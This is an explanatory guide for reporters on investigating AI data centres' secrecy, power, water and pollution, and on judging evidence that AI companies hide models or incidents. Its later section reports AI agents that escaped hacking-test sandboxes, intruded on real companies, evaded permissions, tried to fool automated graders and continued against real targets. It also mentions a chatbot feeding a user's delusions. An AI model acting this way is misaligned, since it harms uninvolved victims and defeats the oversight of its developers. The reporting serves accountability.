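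Officials who sign NDAs mostly say they have little choice. John Estill, the county attorney in Mason County, would prefer not to sign them but sees them as the only way to learn what a company is planning. Others worry that the company will choose another town if they refuse. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) notes that secrecy can help a developer get better terms on land and subsidies and play one location off against another. Any savings for the developer come partly at the expense of the landowner and the town.

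Refusing to sign an NDA does not always end the talks. Chaska, Minnesota, turned one down from the developer CloudHQ, which kept negotiating and has preliminary approval for a large data centre there. This casts doubt on the claim that no project can proceed without an NDA, though Chaska's site may have been unusually attractive, and other cities that refuse might still lose a project.

The main objection is that residents learn of a project too late to affect it. Noël argues in *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen, that companies hide the details until they have their permits and subsidies. Beaver Dam largely fits this description, since the council approved the first agreement and created the tax district before the announcement. Braun thinks officials should tell the public once a proposal is ready for elected officials to consider, and Beaver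 Dam was late even by that standard. The city's development director, Trent Campbell, maintains that it was as open as it could be. Lawmakers in at least ten states have proposed limits on these NDAs, and a ban in Minnesota failed in the state senate on a 32–32 vote.

### Microsoft's pledge

In March 2026 Microsoft said it would stop using NDAs with local governments. In *Putting communities first*, the company says it is looking for its existing agreements worldwide so it can end them. It will still try to keep some trade secrets, such as building designs and security controls, out of released records, and will deal with questions about older records case by case. The pledge does not mention shell companies.

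At an Ohio hearing soon afterwards, Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise. By late October, amid growing public opposition to data centres, Amazon and Google had also said they no longer required officials to sign NDAs, while Meta was "reviewing" its use of them, according to Levy and Huamani (2026, *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money*). OpenAI made a similar pledge in November, with an exception for some confidential business information.

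These promises don't always cover a company's partners. Saxena reports that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. When a company says it has no NDA with a town, a reporter should also ask the town, the state and the utility what agreements they have signed with the company's property developers and contractors.

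## How can outsiders measure a data centre's power, water use and pollution?

A company that admits to owning a data centre may still refuse to say how much electricity and water it uses. Outsiders can often estimate the electricity use from photographs of the cooling equipment, because nearly all the power that computers draw turns into heat. This equipment usually stands outdoors and is visible in satellite images. Water mostly runs through buried pipes, so reporters rely more on permits and utility records to measure its use.

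### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates the power of the largest AI data centres using methods described in its *Methodology*. Its analysts recognise the sites by the cooling units around the building or on its roof, the row of backup generators alongside, and the electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories can look similar from above but seldom have all of these. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are blurry but frequent enough to show when a builder clears the land or finishes a roof. To count fans, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

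Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that visible features, such as the number and diameter of a unit's fans, predict fairly well how much heat it can remove. It then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A data centre's cooling capacity is somewhat larger than its IT power because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

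Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the energy a whole facility uses over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads add 20% to the computers' consumption. Epoch AI's peak PUE is the same ratio for maximum power instead of average energy. It tends to be slightly higher than PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Without better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other companies.

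One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. This estimate can be checked against a permit document, which gives the nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat removed. The nominal capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or about 212 MW, less than 1% above the estimate from the photograph.

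This confirms the cooling capacity, but the power still has to be estimated from it. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power could be anywhere from about 175 to 210 MW. That range assumes the building is full. Actual power could be lower, since a half-empty building has the same fans on the outside.

### How far off the estimates can be

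Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates that a site uses 100 MW, the real figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. These estimates are accurate enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 500 MW one, but not to show that one company's site is 10% bigger than a competitor's.

The cooling model has done better than this in the few direct tests so far. Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit these reference values, so errors may well be larger at new sites.

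The worst reported mistake came from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI's analysts mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 MW). They recognised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. A reporter who didn't know what figure was plausible might have published the estimate.

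Other evidence can narrow the range of estimates for a data centre's power capacity. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle and OpenAI are partners, Epoch AI has six sources, some of them direct reports and others its own models. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Because 147 MW is near the bottom of the range, a news story should also give the range.

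A chip count is better evidence than a fan count, though harder to get. The IT power is the number of chips multiplied by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment. In an invented example, 100,000 chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts of server power would imply 171 megawatts of IT power. But Epoch AI often has to infer the number of chips from the power, and a chip count obtained this way can't corroborate the power estimate.

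Air permits for backup generators also help outsiders estimate a site's power use, because a site often has enough generators to cover its peak demand. This is becoming less common at the largest AI data centres, so adding up their generators can greatly underestimate demand. The cooling model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Photographs also don't show which company is renting the chips inside. A later section discusses whether outsiders would notice an unannounced site.

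### Floodlight's drone over xAI's turbines

In late January 2026 Evan Simon, a reporter at the non-profit climate newsroom Floodlight, flew a thermal drone over a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. The plant supplies Colossus 2, xAI's data centre across the state line in Memphis. Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, published with *The Guardian*, reported that 15 gas turbines were running there without air permits.

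Simon got the idea from the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group that had photographed xAI's first Memphis site from an aeroplane with a handheld thermal camera. In *Inside the reporting*, he told a colleague, Gillies, that he had earned a commercial drone licence, practised for many hours, checked the airspace maps and rented the drone. He first tried a nearby park, but the height limit there kept the drone from getting far enough above the trees. Krystal Polk, who owned a house across the street from the plant, let him take off from her backyard. Simon told GIJN that Floodlight could have hired an aerial imaging firm but wanted to control the images' chain of custody.

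Floodlight showed the drone footage to three experts before reporting how many turbines were running. One was Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Floodlight also used records requests to get emails between xAI's consultants and state regulators, which confirmed that the site had 27 turbines without permits. Other records showed that xAI had used 18 of them since at least November. These documents were as important as the footage, which covers only one visit.

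A thermal camera measures heat, so it can show that a turbine was running when the picture was taken. It can't identify the pollutants in the exhaust. That requires optical gas imaging, which is much more expensive. A thermal image also doesn't show how much electricity a turbine is producing or whether the law requires a permit.

Regulators disagreed about whether the turbines needed permits. Two weeks before the flight, the EPA had reaffirmed its long-standing position that such turbines do. Mississippi's environmental regulator told Floodlight that turbines on trailers counted as mobile units and were exempt while they were temporary. xAI did not answer Floodlight's questions, but it later made a similar argument in court, when the civil rights group NAACP sued it under the Clean Air Act. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the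 company said it had relied on the regulator, which told it in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt. The plaintiffs pointed out that the machines are hardly mobile, since each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court. Less than two weeks earlier, the court had rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to end the case. The court has not yet decided whether xAI is liable.

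The drone and the emails together proved that xAI was running turbines without permits. The claim that this was illegal rested on the EPA's rule and Buckheit's reading of it, so Simon overstated the evidence by telling Gillies that Floodlight had used the drone "to prove" that xAI was violating EPA rules. The October ruling has since made the claim of illegality much stronger.

### The permit that came afterwards

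On 10 March 2026 Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved 41 gas turbines at the site. These are new, permanent machines that will replace the 27 unpermitted ones, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The permit therefore doesn't cover the turbines in Floodlight's footage, though GIJN's account, which mentions a permit "to operate the turbines", could give that impression. Whether xAI needed permits for the old turbines remains unsettled.

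xAI's representative, Brent Mayo, told the board that the permit "goes above and beyond what is required by law". It requires pollution controls on the new turbines, and the company has to model their emissions. Residents at the meeting opposed the permit and doubted that xAI would keep to it. The board upheld its decision in November after a two-day hearing, as Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, reported. Meanwhile the number of temporary turbines had grown. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) put it at 57 by June, so a story that still used Floodlight's count of 27 would have been badly out of date.

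The published pollution figures are estimates of what the turbines could emit, not measurements. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, puts the potential emissions of the 27 turbines at more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, plus smaller amounts of other pollutants. Such estimates normally assume that every turbine runs at full power all year. If the turbines were identical and only 15 ran at any one time, the total would be closer to 940 tons.

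xAI's application for the 41 permanent turbines gives a potential total of over 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The larger plant may therefore pollute less than the smaller one could have, presumably because of the controls, although the two totals may not count the same pollutants. To learn what residents actually breathe, someone would have to measure the air near the plant for weeks and separate the turbines' share from that of traffic and other sources.

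### Bloomberg's map of water stress

For Bloomberg's 2025 investigation of data centres and water, the data reporter Leonardo Nicoletti took the locations of about 8,000 data centres from the market research firm DC Byte, according to GIJN. He laid them over the World Resources Institute's map of water stress, which compares the demand for water in each area with the supply. An algorithm then gave each data centre the highest stress score of any area within 30 miles (48 km). Bloomberg found that about two-thirds of new data centres since 2022 were in water-stressed places.

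Using the highest score pushes this share up, because a circle with a 30-mile radius covers more than 2,800 square miles and one dry area is enough to give the data centre a high score. A wide circle is defensible, since utilities pipe water over long distances and the score at the exact address may be irrelevant. A reporter who adapts the method to another country should check whether the result holds with a smaller circle or with the average score.

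S&P Global's *Beneath the Surface* (2025) projected that 43% of 9,055 data centres would have high exposure to water stress in the 2020s, rising to about 45% by the 2050s. This is lower than Bloomberg's figure but doesn't contradict it, because S&P counted old data centres as well as new ones and used its own threshold for high exposure.

Neither figure measures how much water a data centre uses. A site cooled by air gets the same score as a neighbour that evaporates a million gallons a day. The headline of Bloomberg's story, *AI Is Draining Water from Areas That Need It Most*, therefore needs evidence on water use as well as the map. The map is most useful for choosing which towns to ask for records. Michelle Ma, one of the Bloomberg reporters, said that developers build in dry places because they care much more about cheap, clean energy than about water, and the sunniest places tend to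 be the driest.

### The Chilean document with the wrong unit

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* originally said that a data centre Google proposed to build in Cerrillos, Chile, could use "more than one thousand times" as much water as the municipality's 88,000 residents. Hao (2025) corrected the ratio to 1.045 in December 2025.

Google's environmental report gave the data centre's water use as up to 169 litres a second. At that maximum rate, it would use 5,329,584,000 litres a year, about 1,045 times the 5,097,946.72 litres that Hao relied on for household use in 2019. The household figure came from the local water authority's answer to an information request, in which the authority had mislabelled cubic metres as litres ("litros"). A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so residents had used 5,097,946,720 litres, and the correct ratio is about 1.045.

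Dividing the total by the number of people and days exposes the mistake:

| Unit assumed | Residents' use in 2019 | Per resident per day |
|---|---|---|
| Litres, as the document stated | 5,097,946 litres | 0.16 litres |
| Cubic metres, the correct unit | 5,097,946,720 litres | 159 litres |

The first answer is less than a glass of water a day for drinking, cooking and washing. The second is close to the 180 litres a day that an average Chilean buys, according to the blogger Andy Masley. Masley published a version of this check in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (November 2025), before Hao had found the error, and guessed that someone had recorded cubic metres as litres.

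Hao had suspected the same thing before publication. In a reply to Masley, she wrote that the numbers had seemed strange and that a Chilean colleague had asked the water authority whether it had used the wrong units. The authority never answered. Hao and her colleague then spoke to Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the story, who corroborated the numbers. Hao doesn't say how these people knew, so they may have been relying on the same document. Either way, 0.16 litres a day was implausible, so the arithmetic should have counted for more than the corroboration.

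Hao took full responsibility, and Masley praised her for correcting the book. The new sentence says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

### Permitted maximum or likely use

Masley also objected to the figure of 169 litres a second, because it was the most Google would be allowed to draw. Companies ask for enough water to cover the hottest days with every server running, and usually need much less. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same daily limit, but Masley calculated that they used only about 20% of it, or 275 million gallons in a year. He therefore expected the Cerrillos site to use about 1 million gallons a day. He compared this with the water used by 19,500 people, or 22% of the population of Cerrillos.

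Hao's ratio of 1.045 compares the data centre's water use with that of homes in Cerrillos, while Masley's 0.22 compares it with that of a water system that serves about 650,000 people and probably includes businesses. Masley also miscalculated the data centre's annual use. A million gallons a day is 3.8 million litres a day, or 1.39 billion a year, not the 1.77 billion he gives. The corrected total is 0.27 times Hao's figure for household use. Masley's conclusion still holds, because both calculations put the likely ratio at roughly a quarter.

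Masley claims that the book was wrong by a factor of 4,500. Nobody disputes a factor of 1,000, which comes from the units. The remaining factor of about 4.5 comes from a forecast, based mainly on one other site, of how much water Google would have used.

Hao gives two reasons for keeping the maximum. First, the data centre was only a proposal, and researchers don't agree on how much to discount such figures, so any particular discount would be speculation. Second, companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the water limit for three existing data centres by 48%, citing rising temperatures.

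Her second reason shows that a permit does not set a permanent limit, but it is weak evidence that a typical site will use its full allowance all year. "Could use" is accurate, but many readers will probably take the comparison as a forecast. It would be better to give the figure, label it as a maximum, and add that a Google site with the same limit used about a fifth of it.

A data centre's maximum water use matters for planning a town's water system. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on American public water systems, argues that the overlooked constraint is capacity on peak days. A town has to build enough pipes and treatment plants for the hottest afternoon, even if the data centre uses little water in winter. The paper estimates that US data centres could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity through 2030 if they keep using water as intensively as in 2024. New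 York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day, but comparing the two can mislead because data centres would need that capacity only at peak times.

### Rules for publishing such figures

Outsiders can misread a figure by mistaking its unit or what it counts. The 144,480 gallons a minute in the Omaha permit is the rate at which water circulates through the cooling towers. That adds up to 208 million gallons a day, about a fifth of New York City's supply, but most of it is the same water being reused. Engineers usually assume that roughly 1% evaporates on each pass at full load, so the towers would lose about 2 million gallons a day. Units of power and energy are also easy to confuse. Megawatts measure how fast a site uses energy, and megawatt-hours measure how much it uses in total, so a site that draws 100 MW for a day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours.

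**Reports should specify whether a figure is a maximum, a forecast or a measured average.** Before a site is running, a reporter may have only the company's plan, and even that may be hard to get. Uruguay's environment ministry withheld the water figures for a proposed Google data centre until a researcher, Daniel Pena, sued and won in 2023. The plan was to use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google later switched to cooling without water and said it would cut the project to a third of its original size, so the figure was soon out of date.

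**Separate withdrawal from consumption, and the site from its power supply.** Withdrawal is all the water taken from a source. Consumption is the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Power stations withdraw a great deal of water and return most of it. Masley showed how much this matters with a projection for 2027 by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, which Hao had also used:

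| What the figure counts | Global AI in 2027, billion gallons a year |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal, including at power stations | 1,100–1,700 |
| Consumption, including at power stations | 100–158 |
| Consumption at data centres only | 40–74 |

Hao originally wrote that AI could "consume" the amount in the top row, but has since changed the word to "use". All three rows can be correct, but a reporter writing about a town's drinking water needs the bottom one, and should also say where the water comes from. Koomey points out in *An empirical assessment of data center sites using reclaimed municipal wastewater* that a site cooled with treated sewage does much less environmental harm than one that uses other sources.

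A comparison should help answer the reader's question. While OpenAI was training GPT-4 in Iowa, Microsoft's data centres there used about 11.5 million gallons of water in one month. Hao's book reports this as 6% of the local district's water, while Masley compares it with the water that 14 acres of corn need. Both are right, but most Iowa corn grows on rain rather than the district's supply, so the 6% figure is more useful to residents who share that supply. Masley's comparison for Maricopa County, Arizona, is fairer. Data centres there were expected to use 905 million gallons in 2025, while golf courses use 29 billion gallons a year, which helps readers judge whether data centres are a major cause of the county's water problems.

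**Publish the working.** Hao's endnotes gave both of the Cerrillos figures and the division, which is how Masley was able to find the mistake.

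## What would show that a company is hiding a model or an incident?

Anyone who buys a satellite image can count a data centre's cooling fans, but most traces of an unreleased model or a laboratory accident sit on the developer's own computers. When a source tells a reporter that an AI company is hiding something, the source may mean any of three things:

- The company has a model that it has not announced.
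- The company knows of an incident and has not disclosed it.
- An AI system did something that its developer has not noticed.

A large developer almost always has models it hasn't announced. Companies test models for weeks or months before release, and train others purely for research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers an internal system called "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest named models. Proof that an unannounced model exists is therefore news mainly if the company has denied it, or if the model can do something the public would want to know about.

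When an incident goes unnoticed at first, the company is concealing it only if the company stays silent after someone discovers it in the logs. A reporter who wants to allege concealment therefore needs to know when someone discovered the incident as well as when it happened.

### Four questions to ask of the evidence

Reporters can put the same four questions to each claim:

1. What trace would the activity leave?
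2. Who holds the trace?
3. What innocent cause would leave the same trace?
4. Would we expect to see the trace even if the claim were false?

| | An unannounced model exists | A company knows of an incident | An AI system acted unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Draft announcements, internal test results | Alerts, messages to executives, letters to victims | Logs at the victim's end, the developer's unread records |
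| Holder | Staff, outside testers, customers with early access | Security staff, lawyers, test contractors, victims | Victims, hosting services, the developer |
| Innocent cause | A new name for an old model, an abandoned experiment | A false alarm, an inquiry that has only just begun | A human hacker, a software fault, an authorised test |
| Seen if the claim is false? | Often for a code name, seldom for a finished launch post | Often for an alert, seldom for a letter to a victim | Often for odd traffic, seldom for logs that match on both sides |

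How strongly a document suggests a hidden incident depends mostly on how often such documents exist when nothing serious has happened. Suppose that a developer's security staff open 500 tickets a year and that two of them concern a serious incident. One leaked ticket is then very weak evidence of a cover-up. A letter from the developer telling another company that it entered that company's network is much stronger evidence, because developers don't send such letters about false alarms.

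The questions also help when a reporter finds nothing. A missing trace counts against a claim only if somebody could have seen it. For example, other companies may not have complained about an intrusion because the victim hasn't noticed it.

### How the incidents of summer 2026 became known

To measure how well their models can hack, developers give them exercises in computer environments that are supposed to be closed. During such exercises between January and July 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the internet and entered the systems of unrelated companies. The public learned of this in pieces over about two months.

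The first piece of evidence came from a victim, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, had broken into part of its systems. The company had told law enforcement. Its staff could reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, but they could not tell whose model it was. They assumed that an attacker had either got around the safeguards of a commercial model or used a model that anyone can download. They did not consider the correct explanation, which was that the intrusion came from a developer's own test.

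On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including one it had not released. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relied on a *Wall Street Journal* report, counted from the weekend of the intrusion. A reader could easily take that headline to mean ten days of concealment. The fuller account that OpenAI published in August, in a technical report and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives these dates:

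- Late May: an internal team saw an agent leaving messages where other agents could read them, and saw agents using the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: another alert, about activity on OpenAI's own network, set off an investigation.
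- 20 July: investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face.

If these dates are right, OpenAI was unaware that it was responsible for the incident for most of the ten days, and it told the public about a day after finding out. The technical report's entries for May and June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted, support a different criticism, that OpenAI's oversight was poor. Some staff knew that models were breaking the rules of their tests, but nobody stopped the tests. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

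The 17 July message is the most useful entry for a reporter because Hugging Face received it and can confirm it. A company that knew it was the intruder would have had little reason to ask the victim whether its own data was safe, though it might still have asked if one department didn't know what another had found.

The other dates rely largely on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined the incident, received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and spoke to staff. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Every date in the list falls outside that week. State prosecutors may eventually check these dates. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and others have asked the company to preserve its documents.

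Anthropic found its cases by reviewing its own records. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone reading only a sample would probably have missed them. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the victims.

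In August, while putting transcripts together for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of these for a model to review, and the review found nothing else as serious. Anthropic disclosed all this on 9 September. The January incident is a clear example of the third claim, because the evidence was in the company's files for about seven months before anyone read it.

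The next disclosure came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models for developers. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and an OpenAI model for two. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped. Some of the activity was publicly visible. An agent proposed malicious code to a public software project, and a volunteer maintainer refused it. To an outsider, this would have looked like the work of a human hacker.

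Reporters revealed Meta's incident before Meta announced it. Jyoti Mann of The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and changed them during a test run with Irregular, a firm that builds hacking exercises for developers. Meta confirmed the incident, though apparently not the model's name, and said it was still investigating. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) dates the first report to Thursday 6 August, but *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) cited it on Wednesday 5 August, so the earlier date is more likely.

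Google's case came last, on 18 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test by Irregular. Google confirmed it. Irregular said it had told all the relevant developers in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

| Whose test | When it happened | Who noticed first | First public account |
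|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July, with signs from May | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic, 30 July |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI | AISI, 4 August |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | The Information, about 5 August |
| Google | May | Apparently Irregular | *Wall Street Journal*, 18 September |

Of these cases, Google's comes closest to the second claim. The company knew about the incidents for about seven weeks and said nothing publicly until a newspaper reported them. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) continues "for months", a slight overstatement if Google first learned of the incidents in late July. A company can have decent reasons to wait, such as giving victims time to repair their systems. Google says that it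 made sure the three companies knew, that the model stopped each time it detected that its target was real, and that no damage resulted. But Google has not named the victims or the model, so outsiders can't check its account with the victims.

Companies supplied most of the evidence, because they held the logs. Only one victim is known to have detected an intrusion and announced it, and its announcement made the other cases more likely to come out. OpenAI's admission followed within a week, and Anthropic began its review because of that admission. Reporters added two cases that companies had not announced and filled gaps in those that companies had announced. Reuters was first to report that the agents in the OpenAI incident had reached systems run by Modal Labs, another technology company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, explains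 that a Modal customer had left an opening and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. She also pointed out in July that OpenAI had not said when it realised its models were to blame, and the August report included that information.

Reporters could have investigated Irregular sooner. It was public from 30 July that a fault in the company's test environment had affected Anthropic. The obvious next questions were which other developers used Irregular and whether it had warned them. A supplier's warning also means that more people know about a fault, because staff at each developer that receives the warning have to handle it.

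Reporters can easily confuse sources' accounts of different incidents when a company discloses them close together. Axios noted that the day before OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI had described a separate case in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Two sources who each told a reporter that "an OpenAI model got out" might have meant different events, in which case they would not have corroborated each other.

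Companies' first explanations of incidents have also changed. OpenAI said in July that its models had gone to Hugging Face for the answers to a test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but in September it wrote that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Neither change proves bad faith, and Anthropic said it had put speed first. Still, a reporter covering a first statement should attribute the explanation to the company and revisit it later.

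These cases cannot show how many similar incidents remain unknown. Katie Moussouris, whose firm Luta Security helps companies handle software flaws, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to notice.

### The letter about Q*

Reuters had published a much weaker kind of story in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that several researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some at OpenAI thought that a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") might be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. According to one source, the model could solve maths problems at the level of a schoolchild, which made researchers optimistic about its future.

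The article made at least four claims, and the evidence for them was uneven. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff who wrote it did not reply to the agency's questions. One source said that OpenAI had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to employees. An OpenAI spokesperson said the message only alerted staff to media stories and did not comment on their accuracy. The Verge soon quoted a person familiar with the matter who said that the board had received no such letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing.

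The claim that the project existed has held up best. OpenAI did have an unannounced model, and it mattered commercially. A week after the reports, Altman called them an "unfortunate leak", which is hard to explain if the project was invented. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had become known as Strawberry, and that September OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems in steps and came out of that line of research.

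No copy of the letter appears to have become public. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that Altman's firing resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned that review, but Sutskever's memo to the directors, which accused Altman of lying, also suggests a breakdown in trust. Reuters had described the letter as one factor among several, but many retellings left that out.

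The fourth question shows why the story was weaker evidence than readers took it to be. Every AI developer has projects with code names and researchers who think their latest result is very important, so some staff are likely to be excited or frightened whether or not a discovery is dangerous. Better evidence would have been the letter itself, the test results behind it, or a director willing to confirm having read it.

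### Transcripts from chatbots

Some people send reporters conversations with a chatbot as proof of secret AI activity. In June 2025 Kashmir Hill wrote in the *New York Times* that the paper's technology journalists had received quite a few messages from people who believed ChatGPT had revealed hidden knowledge to them and told them to alert the press. One was Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant. The chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was living in a false reality. When he challenged it, it wrote that it had manipulated him and a dozen others, and urged him to expose it.

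A chatbot's confession that its developer is hiding something is almost worthless as evidence. A language model produces text that fits the conversation so far, and a confession fits very well when a user suspects a conspiracy and asks about it in earnest. The model normally can't see other people's conversations, and it can't see its developer's servers or board meetings. The same transcript would be likely whether or not the company was hiding anything.

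A reporter can check this quickly by starting a new conversation and asking the same questions with the opposite assumption. If the chatbot admits wrongdoing only when the questions assume it, it is following the user's lead. A transcript deserves more attention if it contains something the model could not have made up, such as a working internal web address or the name of an unreleased product that another source confirms. The detail the reporter has checked is then the evidence, and the chatbot's explanation of it adds nothing.

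Hill's story was that ChatGPT was feeding some users' delusions, and the transcripts did prove that directly.

The records from the 2026 tests are also transcripts, but they include the commands a model sent and the replies it received from real computers. The owners of those computers may have matching logs. But what the models wrote about themselves was unreliable. Anthropic first reported, based on what Claude wrote while working, that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude "said it believed". When researchers changed the record to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 often carried on.

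### What Fortune found in an open data store

In March 2026 *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search for them. They included a draft blog post describing a model named Claude Mythos as more capable than any the company had released and as a serious cybersecurity risk. *Fortune* had outside security researchers examine the material and contacted Anthropic, which then blocked public access to the files. The company blamed a human error in setting up its publishing software and confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small number of customers. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

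This evidence is strong on all four questions. A company prepares a finished launch post when it intends to launch something. The post came from Anthropic's own system, so forgery was very unlikely. It could have had an innocent explanation, such as a mock-up or a cancelled product, but the company's confirmation ruled those out. And a company with no such model would hardly have written the post.

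The files revealed much less about whether the model was dangerous. A draft announcement is marketing, and a developer may want its product to sound powerful. *Fortune* could report that Anthropic described the model as a security risk, but Anthropic still held the test results that would support that description. The files also didn't show wrongdoing, since companies in every industry keep products secret until launch.

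The files were open to the public, but a reporter who guesses a password or gets around an access control to reach similar material may be committing a crime, even if the files turn out to be important.

### Which incidents companies have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority. As LawAI sets out, the term covers four situations:

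- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers at its core), and this leads to harm
- a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

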